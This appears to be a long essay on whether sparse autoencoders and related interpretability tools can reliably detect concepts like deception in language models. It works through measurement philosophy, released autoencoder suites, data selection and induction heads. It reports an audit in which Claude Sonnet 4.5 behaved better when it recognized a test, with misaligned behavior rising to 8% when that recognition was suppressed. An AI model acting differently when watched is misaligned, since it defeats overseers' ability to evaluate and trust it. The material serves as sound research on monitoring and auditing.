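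The argument from coincidence is harder to apply, because it needs instruments with different sources of error. If a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder find the same direction, this may be partly because both can find only directions. It would be stronger evidence if they agreed with a method that doesn't look for directions, such as copying whole activations from one prompt to another.

A more basic difference is that the physics of a microscope, as Hacking notes, is entirely independent of the cells under it, so a biologist can misunderstand optics and still be right about cells. The theory behind a sparse autoencoder is about neural networks, which are also what the autoencoder is used to study, so a mistake about how the autoencoder works is also a mistake about the network.

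Hacking's argument therefore best supports a user who claims only that a latent marks some stable structure, and who has confirmed this by other means. Saying what the structure is takes more theory. In 1947, *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene. Hacking cites the molecular biologist G. S. Stent, who said this title made no sense because there was so little theory of the gene at the time. The picture could be accurate without showing anyone that its subject was a gene, and a latent can likewise be real without being a latent for deception.

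### How thermometers improved

The early history of thermometers is a closer comparison, because their makers had no independent way to find the true temperature. *Inventing Temperature*, by the philosopher Hasok Chang, tells this history. NYU lecture notes on the book compare thermometers that all read 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Each scale assumes that its liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises, but testing that assumption requires a thermometer already known to be correct. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

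In the nineteenth century, Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how they were built. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes such agreement as a minimal condition for treating temperature as a measurable quantity, since an object can't have several temperatures just because the instruments differ. Regnault found that air thermometers were more consistent than other types, and he could show this without knowing what heat was. He had no final proof, because someone could always vary another detail of the construction.

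Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. The HPS Podcast summarizes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that all measurement develops this way, including tests of people's sense of smell.

Sparse autoencoders don't yet pass Regnault's test, which requires instruments of the same type to agree with one another. Retraining one from different random weights can change more than half of its latents. Passing the test wouldn't be enough to validate them, either. Identical water thermometers would pass, but a single reading could stand for two temperatures because water contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, then expands.

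A tool can help correct the theory behind it. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a circular representation of the days of the week, although each latent has only a single direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from physics. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he designed his oil-drop experiment, but his measurements could have shown that it doesn't. Relying on a theory to test it is a serious problem only if doing so guarantees a favorable result.

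By this standard, a list of sparse latents isn't evidence that a network has sparse features, because an autoencoder always produces such a list. The size of the reconstruction error is better evidence, because it could be large. The shapes formed by groups of latents are better evidence too, because they could contradict the theory, as the weekday circle did.

### Four claims about one direction

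The following example is original, although some of its tests come from published work. Suppose the auditor averages a model's activations separately over many deceptive answers and many honest ones, then subtracts the honest average from the deceptive one. She could make any of four claims about the resulting vector, v.

| Claim | What must be true | Test | How much of the linear hypothesis it needs |
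|---|---|---|---|
| v predicts deception | Deceptive answers extend further along v in the cases she will meet | Score new cases from unfamiliar settings | None in advance |
| Adding v makes the model deceive more | Later layers respond in this way to a shift along v | Add v and compare the effect with random vectors of the same length | None in advance |
| v is how the model represents deception | v carries information about deception itself, and the model uses it as such | Vary deception separately from whatever accompanies it, then remove v, then insert it into honest cases | The weak form, for this concept, model and layer |
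| The model has no other representation of deception | Nothing else in the model does the same job | Remove v and search for deception that remains | More than the strong form |

The claim that v predicts deception is only about a correlation. It could be true even if v tracked a hesitant tone, as long as the model kept using that tone when it lied.

The claim that adding v increases deception is causal, but it doesn't require the model to store deception along a line. In the weekday circle, for example, the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to Monday's position gives exactly Tuesday. Adding the same vector to Thursday gives a point 1.76 from the center and 18 degrees back toward Wednesday. A researcher who tried the vector only on Mondays would think she had found a "next day" direction. Her result would be correct for Mondays,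 but extending it to other days would require assuming that the same vector works everywhere.

The claim that v is how the model represents deception also needs an account of what it takes to represent something. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, the part of the network that carries it, from its *content*, what it represents. Here, v is the proposed vehicle and deception the proposed content. Evidence that the model uses v doesn't settle whether v represents deception, hesitation or something else that accompanies both.

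Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three conditions, taken from Harding (2023), for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the model misrepresent the property. For example, the auditor could take the component along v from a deceptive answer and insert it into an honest one. If v represents deception, the model should then be more likely to describe the honest answer as deceptive. Williams and colleagues report that the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann set a similar condition for beliefs, that the information must cause behavior appropriate to its content.

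Harding argues that the repeated removal of information used in amnesic probing can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one. The auditor therefore also needs to test v on honest answers in a hesitant tone and deceptive ones in a confident tone. If v passes all these tests, it is an instance of the weak linear representation hypothesis. By claiming that v is how the model represents deception, she commits herself to the view that this model represents deception linearly, but not to any view about how it represents other concepts.

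Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Neuroscientists can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a larger mechanism or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither is the only correct level of description. On this view, the splitting of latents is a problem only if one expects a unique list of features.

This view allows several descriptions at different levels, but it doesn't allow incompatible accounts of the same step to both be true. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two studies that gave apparently valid explanations of the same model using inconsistent mechanisms. The auditor would be safer claiming that v is one vehicle for deception at one layer, but that is still a claim about the network and could be false.

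The strong form is not enough to show that no other representation exists, because a concept can have more than one direction. Baseball, for example, has separate latents for images and text.

A test that removes v can mislead in two ways. Suppose the model deceives whenever either v or another direction, w, is active. If both are active, removing v changes nothing, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use v. If removing v stops the deception in every case she tries, she may wrongly conclude that the model needs v to deceive, when w was just inactive in those cases. More tests can make a conclusion about v more plausible, but they can't cover every situation or every form of representation.

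Two people can therefore use the same vector while one commits to no claim about linearity and the other commits to more than the strong form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that sparse autoencoders have a theory built into them, but a user's commitment to that theory depends on what she concludes from the output.

### Judging tools by results

Some researchers judge tools mainly by what they can do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress with *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. It recommends first trying simple methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and designing new ones only when these fail.

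In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet as an example. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so researchers tried to suppress this recognition, and simple steering worked better than more complex methods. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, reports that subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the measured rate of misaligned behavior from 0% to 8%.

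An advantage of the pragmatic approach is that a proxy task can show that a tool is useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. Under this approach, researchers drop a tool that does no better than prompting, however elegant its theory. For many purposes, users only need to claim that a direction predicts or changes a behavior.

However, researchers still rely on theory when they choose tasks. Someone who studies awareness of evaluation already thinks that models behave differently when they recognize a test, and that this difference matters for safety. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how their theories would change the world. Proxy tasks may therefore favor discoveries whose uses are already easy to imagine.

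Researchers also rely on theory when they interpret the results. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the approach but objects that it doesn't explain how anyone would notice if a proxy task stopped tracking the real goal. For example, treating the 8% result as the model's rate of misaligned behavior when it doesn't recognize a test assumes that subtracting the vector removed the recognition and little else. If the subtraction also weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, the 8% partly measures that. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would test for general damage to the model, but not for a side effect specific to this vector.

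A result of 0% after steering would have been even harder to interpret. The model might have been well behaved, or it might still have recognized the test through a representation that the vector missed. To conclude that the model was well behaved, a researcher would need evidence that no such representation existed. A researcher who had meant to claim only that a vector changes behavior would then have to support the most demanding of the four claims.

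*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a stronger objection, that pursuing better scores displaces pursuing understanding, so researchers should commit to one or the other. This seems too strict, because a team can use proxy tasks to choose its tools and run separate experiments on what a direction represents. But those experiments take extra work, and a team that rewards only scores may never run them, even though a better score doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

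### "Every instrument assumes something"

Every instrument assumes something, and a defender of these tools could reply that nobody stops using thermometers for this reason. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests a condition under which this reply is enough: the theories supporting an observation are independent of the theory being tested. A nurse's thermometer reading meets this condition, because the theory of the thermometer doesn't depend on whether her patient has an infection.

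The reply is also enough for an auditor who uses a direction only as an alarm and measures its error rates on labeled cases. Her labels come from transcripts, not from the linear representation hypothesis, so assuming the hypothesis doesn't guarantee a good score. She can also keep checking that new cases resemble her test cases.

The reply isn't enough when the disputed theory is built into the tool and the output would look much the same if the theory were false. Gravitational-wave physicists face a similar problem because they extract signals using models based on general relativity and then want to test the models against those signals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways they reduce the risk. They subtract the predicted signal to see whether the remainder looks like noise, and they check whether the low- and high-frequency parts of the signal give consistent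 results. More generally, scientists can weaken an assumption, see how much the result changes, and include that change in the reported uncertainty.

Users of sparse autoencoders could do the same. They could use both linear and nonlinear probes to look for information about deception in the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, then test whether the network uses what they find. They could also repeat an analysis with several dictionaries and report how much the conclusion varies. These checks wouldn't remove every assumption, but some could produce evidence against the assumptions built into the tool.

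Bad instruments rest on assumptions just as good ones do. In 1800, the anatomist Xavier Bichat refused to allow a microscope in his laboratory. Hacking thinks this was perfectly sensible, because microscopes then showed mainly their own distortions. The refusal stopped being sensible once better lenses, stains and independent methods let people tell the distortions from the tissue.

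## What is fixed when a tool is released

Most people who use a sparse autoencoder download one that someone else trained, because training a full set takes a lot of compute and storage. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 of them for Google's open Gemma 2 models, using over a fifth of the compute that went into training GPT-3 and more than 20 million gigabytes of storage. A user who loads one of these autoencoders accepts its makers' choices of layer, number of latents, sparsity level, architecture and training text, and often gets labels and scores too.

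### What the makers write about the theory

Toolmakers are fairly open in their technical papers about the theory they assume. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and stated explicitly that the approach assumes sparse, linear features that outnumber the dimensions. They mention the circular features that Engels and colleagues found and the onion representations of Csordás and colleagues, but still call the superposition hypothesis a "valuable framework".

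Lieberum and colleagues make a weaker claim, that "a significant fraction" of activations are sparse sums of meaningful vectors. This is close to the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. In *Gemma Scope 2*, which presents a larger suite for the Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write only that such sums can approximate many activations well. Both Google papers call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features the network is hypothesized to have, whereas He and colleagues call the learned directions "features".

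These qualifications are missing from the page where many users start. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card, which accompanies the autoencoders for one of the chat models, doesn't mention linearity or superposition. It compares a sparse autoencoder to a microscope that breaks activations down into "the underlying concepts". A reader could reasonably think these concepts are known to be there, but McDougall and colleagues call them hypothesized.

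The card also gives a few lines of code for loading an autoencoder with SAELens, an open-source library. The user supplies the name of the release and a string such as "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small", which specifies the layer, the number of latents and the sparsity level. SAELens has its own catalogue, and Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base* page lists an identifier, a position in the network and a dictionary size for each autoencoder. A user has to read the makers' paper to learn about the training text or the loss function.

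Even the basic facts need checking. The card for the 4-billion-parameter chat model describes one of its folders as containing autoencoders trained on the 270-million-parameter base model, presumably because the text was left over from a template.

| Choice | What it assumes | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The concept is readable at that place in the network | Choose among the released layers |
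| Dictionary size | Concepts divide up about this finely | Choose among the released sizes |
| Sparsity level | About this many features are present at once | Choose among a few settings |
| Architecture | Concepts occupy regions of a certain shape | Look it up, but usually retrain to change it |
| Training text | It contains enough examples of the concepts she cares about | Read a description, or sometimes obtain the text |
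| Labels | The texts that activate a latent most show what it stands for | Read the texts and write her own label |
| Scores | A high score means that the latents match features | Run other tests |

### Sparsity as a target

Gemma Scope 2 offers the most choice. For four layers of each model, users can pick residual-stream autoencoders with about 16,000 to a million latents, of which roughly 10, 50 or 150 are active on average. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* labels these three settings "small", "medium" and "big" and suggests medium for most people. The exact averages are in a configuration file. A beginner who follows this advice may not realize she has accepted an estimate of how many features are present in a token.

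The training also pushes the autoencoder toward that estimate. McDougall and colleagues replaced the usual sparsity penalty with

λ(2/n*)(n − n*)²

where n is the number of active latents and n* is the target. With a target of 50, having 60 active latents adds a penalty of 4λ, and so does having 40. An ordinary sparsity penalty always favors fewer latents, but this one also discourages a description that is shorter than the target.

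They added a second penalty on latents that are active too often, and an aggressive version eliminated every latent active more than 10% of the time. Suppose a quarter of the training text is computer code, and the network represents every token of it with the same direction. No single latent in a dictionary trained with the aggressive penalty could match that feature. Several latents would have to divide it up, or part of it would end up in the reconstruction error. The penalty makes the theory that features are sparse into a constraint on latents, so a user can't tell from the latents alone whether the network's own features are sparse.

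The rule had a practical reason, since McDougall and colleagues found that frequent latents were slightly harder to interpret. But removing them also makes the dictionary look more like what the theory predicts.

In a TopK autoencoder, the sparsity level can affect later results more directly. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models with autoencoders that allow 50 or 100 active latents per token. The team uses them to compare benchmarks by listing the latents active on the last token of each question and treating each latent as a "micro-capability". With a limit of 50, which was fixed before anyone looked at a benchmark, a question about sock colors and a question about number theory can each involve at most 50 micro-capabilities.

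### An architecture that changes after training

He et al. trained their autoencoders with TopK but released them with thresholds, as in JumpReLU. Suppose three latents have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Only the first two are active during training with k = 2, but all three are active in the released version if its threshold is 0.6.

He and colleagues prefer the thresholds because a latent can then switch on even when others are stronger. This helps users check whether a particular concept is present. But Hindupur and colleagues showed that the two designs suit concepts of different shapes. Training found directions that worked when latents competed, and the user reads them without that competition. He and colleagues explain the conversion in their paper, but someone who knows only that the autoencoders are "TopK" would misunderstand what switches a latent on.

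The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which predict a feed-forward layer's output, contain a different structural choice. McDougall and colleagues added a direct linear path alongside the latents:

ŷ = Dz + c + Sx

Here Dz + c is the same sum over latents as in a sparse autoencoder's decoder, x is the layer's input and S is a learned matrix. The linear path through S improved reconstruction and gave simpler attribution graphs. With it, the latents no longer have to account for anything the layer does linearly, so a user who browses them to find out what the layer does will see mostly the nonlinear part.

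### Text the autoencoder learned from

An autoencoder is more likely to learn a latent for a concept that is common in its training text. Zhengfu He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public collection, so others can check how often a concept occurs in it. Google and Alibaba trained their base-model autoencoders on unreleased text similar to the language models' own training text. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder, while Alibaba Cloud reports 0.5 billion for Qwen-Scope.

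Lieberum and colleagues tested their autoencoders on different kinds of writing and got the worst results on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. A "deception" latent that worked on English conversations might therefore miss the same behavior in Polish.

Chat models raise a similar problem. Developers first train a base model on general text and then adapt it to conversation. Most of the Qwen-Scope autoencoders come from base models, but Qwen's model card says that using them on the adapted models is also "reasonable" in most situations.

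Lieberum and colleagues tested this practice on Gemma 2. They inserted an autoencoder's reconstructions into the chat model and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. An autoencoder trained on the base model did almost as little damage as one trained on the chat model, but it did less well when they measured how accurately it reconstructed the activations themselves. They speculate that the chat model had learned some new features that matter little for predicting the next token.

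If so, the more favorable score hides the features that an auditor of a chat model might care about most, possibly including a tendency to mislead users. Google's later suite includes autoencoders fine-tuned on the chat models' own responses, which reduces this risk but does not show that every relevant feature has a latent.

### Labels and scores

Each layer has tens of thousands of latents, too many to label by hand. The usual method, as the Qwen team describes it, is to collect passages where a latent is strongly active and have a language model summarize what the passages have in common. This assumes that the strongest cases are typical and that a short description can cover them. If a latent is strongly active on confessions of lying and weakly active on apologies in general, its label will probably mention only lying.

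Users can search these labels on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many of the releases. On its *Qwen Scope* page, they can look up a latent by label or number, but the option to run their own text through the model isn't enabled. To test a label on new sentences, they have to load the model and the autoencoder themselves.

McDougall and colleagues score labels by how well they predict which passages activate a latent, and Heap and colleagues found this general kind of score unreliable. Such scores also don't help much in choosing between architectures. Lieberum and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which JumpReLU, TopK and a third design received similar human ratings and similar automated scores, although the designs are based on different assumptions about the shape of a concept.

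Reconstruction scores with the same name can measure different quantities. Lieberum et al. divide the error by the error of always guessing the average activation. He et al. define "explained variance" by dividing the error by the activation's total squared length. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 9, the activations vary around it with a variance of 1, and the autoencoder's squared error is 0.3. The autoencoder explains 70% of the variance by the first definition and 97% by the second, because the total squared length includes that of the average activation. A user who compared the two figures would think that one autoencoder was far better, even if both figures described the same one.

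### How latent 6159 became a "Chinese-language feature"

One of the Qwen team's case studies shows how a numbered latent gets a name. After training, latent 6159 was one of many directions that helped to reconstruct activations. The team then examined a response in which a model, prompted in English, had unexpectedly mixed in some Chinese. They ranked the latents by their activity on this response and reported that this revealed "a highly activated Chinese-language feature", number 6159.

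Before its case study, *Qwen-Scope* describes latents as a "candidate vocabulary" and notes that steering rests on the hypothesis that the model encodes concepts as directions. The case study takes that hypothesis as given. It treats latent 6159 as the Chinese-language feature and attributes the faulty response to the model entering a direction associated with generating Chinese.

The ranking can't support that explanation by itself. Once a response contains Chinese characters, any latent that responds to them will be active, whether or not it caused them. The better evidence is that the Chinese disappeared when the team suppressed the latent during generation. They steer by changing the activation h to

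h′ = h + αd

where d is the latent's direction and α is negative for suppression. If the latent's strength is 3 and α is −5, the result corresponds to a strength of −2, which the autoencoder itself could never produce. The intervention can therefore do more than remove the latent.

This result supports one of the previous section's four claims about a direction, the one about changing behavior, at least for this response. The name implies the stronger claim about what the direction represents. The latent could instead represent switching between languages, or one kind of Chinese text. The team could test this by checking whether the latent is active in conversations that are entirely in Chinese, and whether suppressing it there has the same effect.

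The difference may not matter for fixing a faulty response. The Qwen team also adds a loss term during fine-tuning to discourage activity in language-specific latents, and they can judge the result by counting how often the model still mixes languages. But Alibaba Cloud's announcement makes a broader claim, that the whole toolkit turns the model's computations into "human-understandable concepts and patterns".

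Some users of released tools still treat superposition as a hypothesis. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which uses *Gemma Scope 2*, calls it only a "hypothesised cause" of neurons with several meanings. But the paper introduces sparse autoencoders with a plain ReLU encoder and omits the learned threshold that each latent has in the released ones.

The auditor's report could change in the same way as the Qwen case study. She finds a latent whose strongest examples involve lying, labels it "deception", and later writes that "the deception feature" stayed at zero. The word "the" implies that the model has only one such feature and that her latent is that feature, but she has tested neither claim.

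### What the releases give to critics

The releases also make it much easier to test these assumptions. Lieberum and colleagues included autoencoders with six dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, trained on the same layers with matching sparsity settings, so that others could study how latents split as dictionaries grow. For some layers, McDougall and colleagues released extra autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, for one combination of size and sparsity. Anyone can use these, without training their own, to repeat the comparison by Paulo and Belrose, in which many latents did not recur between runs.

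Several makers also state the limits of their tools. Both Google papers warn that there is no consensus on how to measure an autoencoder's quality. The card for *REINS SAE*, a small release for two Qwen models, reports reconstruction error and unused latents, but adds that these figures "do not establish the semantics or safety of any individual feature". An auditor who read that sentence next to a latent's label would have a fairly good idea of what she still had to test.

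In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues published a list of open problems for users of Gemma Scope. The problems included whether sparse autoencoders find a model's "true" concepts and how they could efficiently capture circular features. McDougall and colleagues included neither question in their list for Gemma Scope 2, although earlier sections show that neither had been settled by then. Their list still includes a question about "truly nonlinear features". They explain that they have become more interested in practical uses and less in new architectures. This fits Google DeepMind's decision to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority after its negative results.

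So a user who doubts the assumptions has good material for testing them but few ready-made alternatives, because the suites described here all use dictionaries of directions. She can take a released dictionary and apply methods that group its latents into curved shapes, but she would probably have to train her own to get a distance-based design such as SpaDE.

### Models built to be interpretable

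A different response is to build a network whose internal structure is known in advance. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs object that the usual tools explain models nobody trained to be explainable in those terms. Their language model Steerling-8B has an extra module, just before its output, that represents the activation as a sum of known concepts, plus parts for whatever the concepts don't cover.

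The model's score for each possible next word is a linear function of this sum, so it divides exactly into contributions from the sum's terms. For example, a score of 5 for "Paris" might consist of 3 from a concept for France, 1.5 from one for capital cities, and 0.5 from the remainder. There is no reconstruction error, and amplifying or suppressing a concept is a simple edit to the sum.

The concepts come from Atlas, a labeling system that Madsen and colleagues built for the purpose. It reduced hundreds of millions of document tags to more than 33,000 concepts, then labeled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. The company reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

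A user who switches to Steerling-8B still relies on the linear representation hypothesis, since every known concept is a direction. But the designers built this module to represent concepts that way, so she no longer has to guess whether the hypothesis holds there. Instead, she has to assume that a concept's direction carries only what its label describes, and that information about the concept doesn't also pass through the remainder. If the model learned a form of deception that no Atlas concept describes, an auditor would have to look for it in the remainder. The exact division also applies only to the last step, after an ordinary transformer has done most of the computation.

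Other designers try to prevent superposition during training. They hope this will make each neuron easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe networks with sparse weights or sparse activations, in which only a few neurons can help represent any one feature. This approach assumes that superposition is a main reason neurons are hard to interpret. Lecomte and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption, because they found that neurons can mix features even when there is room for all of them. Success is easy to check, though, because a researcher can examine the neurons directly without first training a dictionary.

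The larger difficulty for an auditor is that all these designs require changing the model, not just the tool. If she is examining a model that a company has already trained in the ordinary way, she can't learn what it is doing by studying a more interpretable model of a different kind.

### Language models that describe activations

Researchers can use a language model to describe another model's activations in words. They fine-tune this *explainer* to take in an activation from the target model and answer questions about it. Neuronpedia already lists one such tool, natural language autoencoders, in the same menu as its circuit tracer.

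An explainer receives the whole activation, so it doesn't require features to be directions. If the network stores the days of the week on a circle, the explainer could in principle learn to read it. This makes it a more useful independent check on a linear probe than a sparse autoencoder is.

Many explainers are based on what Barez and colleagues call the *privileged access hypothesis*, the claim that a model used to interpret itself can, with proper elicitation, draw on internal information that nobody could reliably recover from its behavior. Researchers therefore usually start the explainer as a copy of the target model.

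Barez and colleagues review the evidence, much of it from 2026, and find it mixed. Lindsey and, separately, Fornasiere and colleagues inserted vectors for particular concepts into models' activations, and the models sometimes detected them, even without training to do so. Explainers that start as copies of the target also usually work better than those that start from a different model. This suggests that the target already has much of what it needs to interpret its own activations, though a copy may work better only because it is already adapted to activations in that format.

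The experiments with inserted concepts used vectors made by methods such as subtracting one average activation from another, so they tested only concepts represented as directions. Detecting an inserted direction shows that a model has some access to its own states, but not that it could report a concept it stores in another form.

Song and colleagues asked models to predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted that of other models, so their apparent self-knowledge may come from general reasoning about how such systems behave.

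Karvonen and colleagues asked AI agents to predict how a model would behave if circumstances were different. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. Li and colleagues found that a system can solve the standard tests for explainers without any access to the target model's internal states, so a good score doesn't show that an explainer has read the activation.

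Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but not reliable. That seems fair, because an explainer can produce a fluent, plausible sentence by guessing from context, and a reader would struggle to distinguish it from one based on privileged access.

If an explainer reports that the target model intends to mislead the user, an auditor could give the same transcript to a model that can't see the activations. If that model reaches the same conclusion, the explainer has added little. She could also give the explainer an activation from an unrelated conversation and check whether its description changes. She also has reason to be cautious when the explainer reports nothing suspicious, because it may have started as a copy of the target model.

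## Whether assumptions pass between safety and capabilities work

The two teams from the first section, one auditing a model and the other trying to improve its code, downloaded the same sparse autoencoder. They could share this *tool* and nothing else. One team might also borrow a *finding* from the other, such as that certain attention heads copy earlier text, or adopt an *assumption*, a claim that its conclusions depend on but that it has not tested. There is good evidence that tools and findings move between safety and capabilities work. There is less evidence about assumptions, and much of it comes from the wording of individual papers.

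### The same tools in audits and in training

Safety teams at large developers already use these tools on commercial models. Google DeepMind's work on probes for cyberattack requests informed the probes now running in Gemini. In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic steered the model to suppress its recognition that it was being tested. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists this audit among interpretability work that led to a specific and tested action.

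In capabilities work, several groups use sparse autoencoders to choose training data. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) looked for a small but varied set of examples for teaching a model to follow instructions. Working at Meta, they trained an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on a Llama model. One of their methods goes through the candidates from the longest instruction to the shortest and keeps each one that activates a latent not activated by the examples already chosen. They trained another Llama model on the chosen examples and measured how often it obeyed instructions that a program can check.

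In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) selected and ordered mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. They used latents to find problems that would change a small model strongly and in different ways, and added the problems the model always failed. They then sorted the chosen problems into ten clusters by which latents were active, ordered each cluster from easy to hard, and drew each training batch mostly from one cluster.

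In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) used a released Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder with the "medium" sparsity setting to pick 100 examples for training other companies' models. They ranked the autoencoder's latents by how strongly and steadily each was active across a dataset, then kept the examples that most activated the top few.

The table gives percentages for each method, the best rival way of choosing or ordering data, and ordinary training on the full dataset.

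| Study and setting | Measure | Autoencoder method | Best rival | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 1,000 examples | Prompts obeyed | 26.8 | 21.6 | 36.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, 3,000 examples | Prompts obeyed | 29.8 | 30.3 | 36.2 |
| Jing and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics score | 52.6 | 50.6 | 49.5 |
| Jing and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics score | 61.9 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
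| Swift and Psounis, Llama | Win rate | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Swift and Psounis, Qwen | Win rate | 13.7 | 15.6 | 12.2 |

The gains are real in some settings but mostly modest. With 3,000 examples, simply picking the longest instructions beat Yang and colleagues' method. On a second dataset of the same size, their method scored about 4 points higher than the best alternative. Length may still explain part of the method's success, because it considers long instructions first, and they found a correlation of 0.92 between text length and the number of latents activated.

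The smaller model in Jing and colleagues' study also reached a target accuracy in 42% fewer training steps. With the larger model, the next-best method ordered problems using raw activations, without an autoencoder, and scored only half a point lower. The Llama win rates in Swift and Psounis' study come from 300 prompts, so 0.95% is about three wins and 0.55% is fewer than two. On separate benchmarks, their Llama model scored slightly lower than one trained on 100 random examples.

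None of these gains requires a latent to match a feature of the network. Swift and Psounis used an autoencoder trained on Gemma to choose data for Llama and Qwen, so they needed only a statistical connection between the latents' activity and an example's usefulness. *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, describes an autoencoder with 32 latents, which GPT-5 labels by reading the 15 responses that activate each one most. That is too few latents to cover all of a language model's features, but they may still be a convenient way to sort responses.

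### Induction heads and new architectures

The best-documented finding to move from safety work into capabilities work concerns *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever came after it. In the earlier "Aunt Sally" prompt, such a head would predict "Sally" after the second "Aunt". In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's *in-context learning*, its ability to use information from earlier in the prompt.

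Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. *State space models* carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, which takes much less computation on long texts, but they had been worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two artificial tasks to find out why, and credited Olsson and colleagues with connecting these tasks to in-context learning. In the first task, the model must recall the token that followed a special marker. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%, while attention scored 100%. In the second, associative recall, the model must remember several pairs and return the partner of a given token. The same two models scored 86% and 78%, and attention again scored 100%.

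Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering what followed a particular event and at comparing tokens across a text. They designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part keeps a record of recent tokens, a multiplication checks for a match, and another part stores the value to recall. H3 scored at least 99.8% on both tasks.

On ordinary web text, H3 reached a *perplexity* of 21.0, where lower means the model predicts the next token better. The better of the two older designs reached 24.0, and a transformer reached 20.6. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached 19.6. But adding two attention layers to an older design gave 19.8, so most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer probably didn't come from H3.

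Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, extended the tasks to larger vocabularies and much longer sequences, and described them as grounded in work on mechanistic interpretability. Their design, Hyena, matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training computation at roughly 350 million parameters. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, designed a state space model that keeps or ignores information depending on each input. For this idea they drew on the induction-head task and *selective copying*, a variant of an older memory test.

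The discovery of induction heads, an interpretability finding, was one of several influences on the designs of Mamba and H3. Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced Mamba's design, which is roughly right, but Gu and Dao give selective copying equal prominence and also connect their mechanism to the gates in older recurrent networks. Fu and colleagues say that linear attention, an approximation of attention that takes less compute, loosely inspired H3.

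These designers borrowed a way to test models that doesn't require assuming that features are directions or that networks use superposition. They also didn't need Olsson and colleagues to be right about how much in-context learning depends on induction heads, a claim Gu and Dao call a hypothesis, because a model that can't recall earlier tokens is at a disadvantage either way. The designers did need scores on artificial tasks to predict performance on real text, and they checked this. For example, Poli and colleagues found that different designs ranked in the same order on the tasks as on a large text collection.

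### Ideas from outside safety work

Safety researchers took most of the theory behind sparse autoencoders from other research. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google trained word embeddings for language processing in 2013, and in these the step from "king" to "queen" was parallel to the steps between similar word pairs. Elhage and colleagues later cited this result as evidence that language models also represent features as directions.

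Sparse coding is older still. Yang and colleagues trace it to Olshausen and Field's 1997 work on how the brain might represent images. In 2006, signal processing researchers developed K-SVD, a method for learning dictionaries, and in 2013 Makhzani and Frey introduced the k-sparse autoencoder, the basis of TopK.

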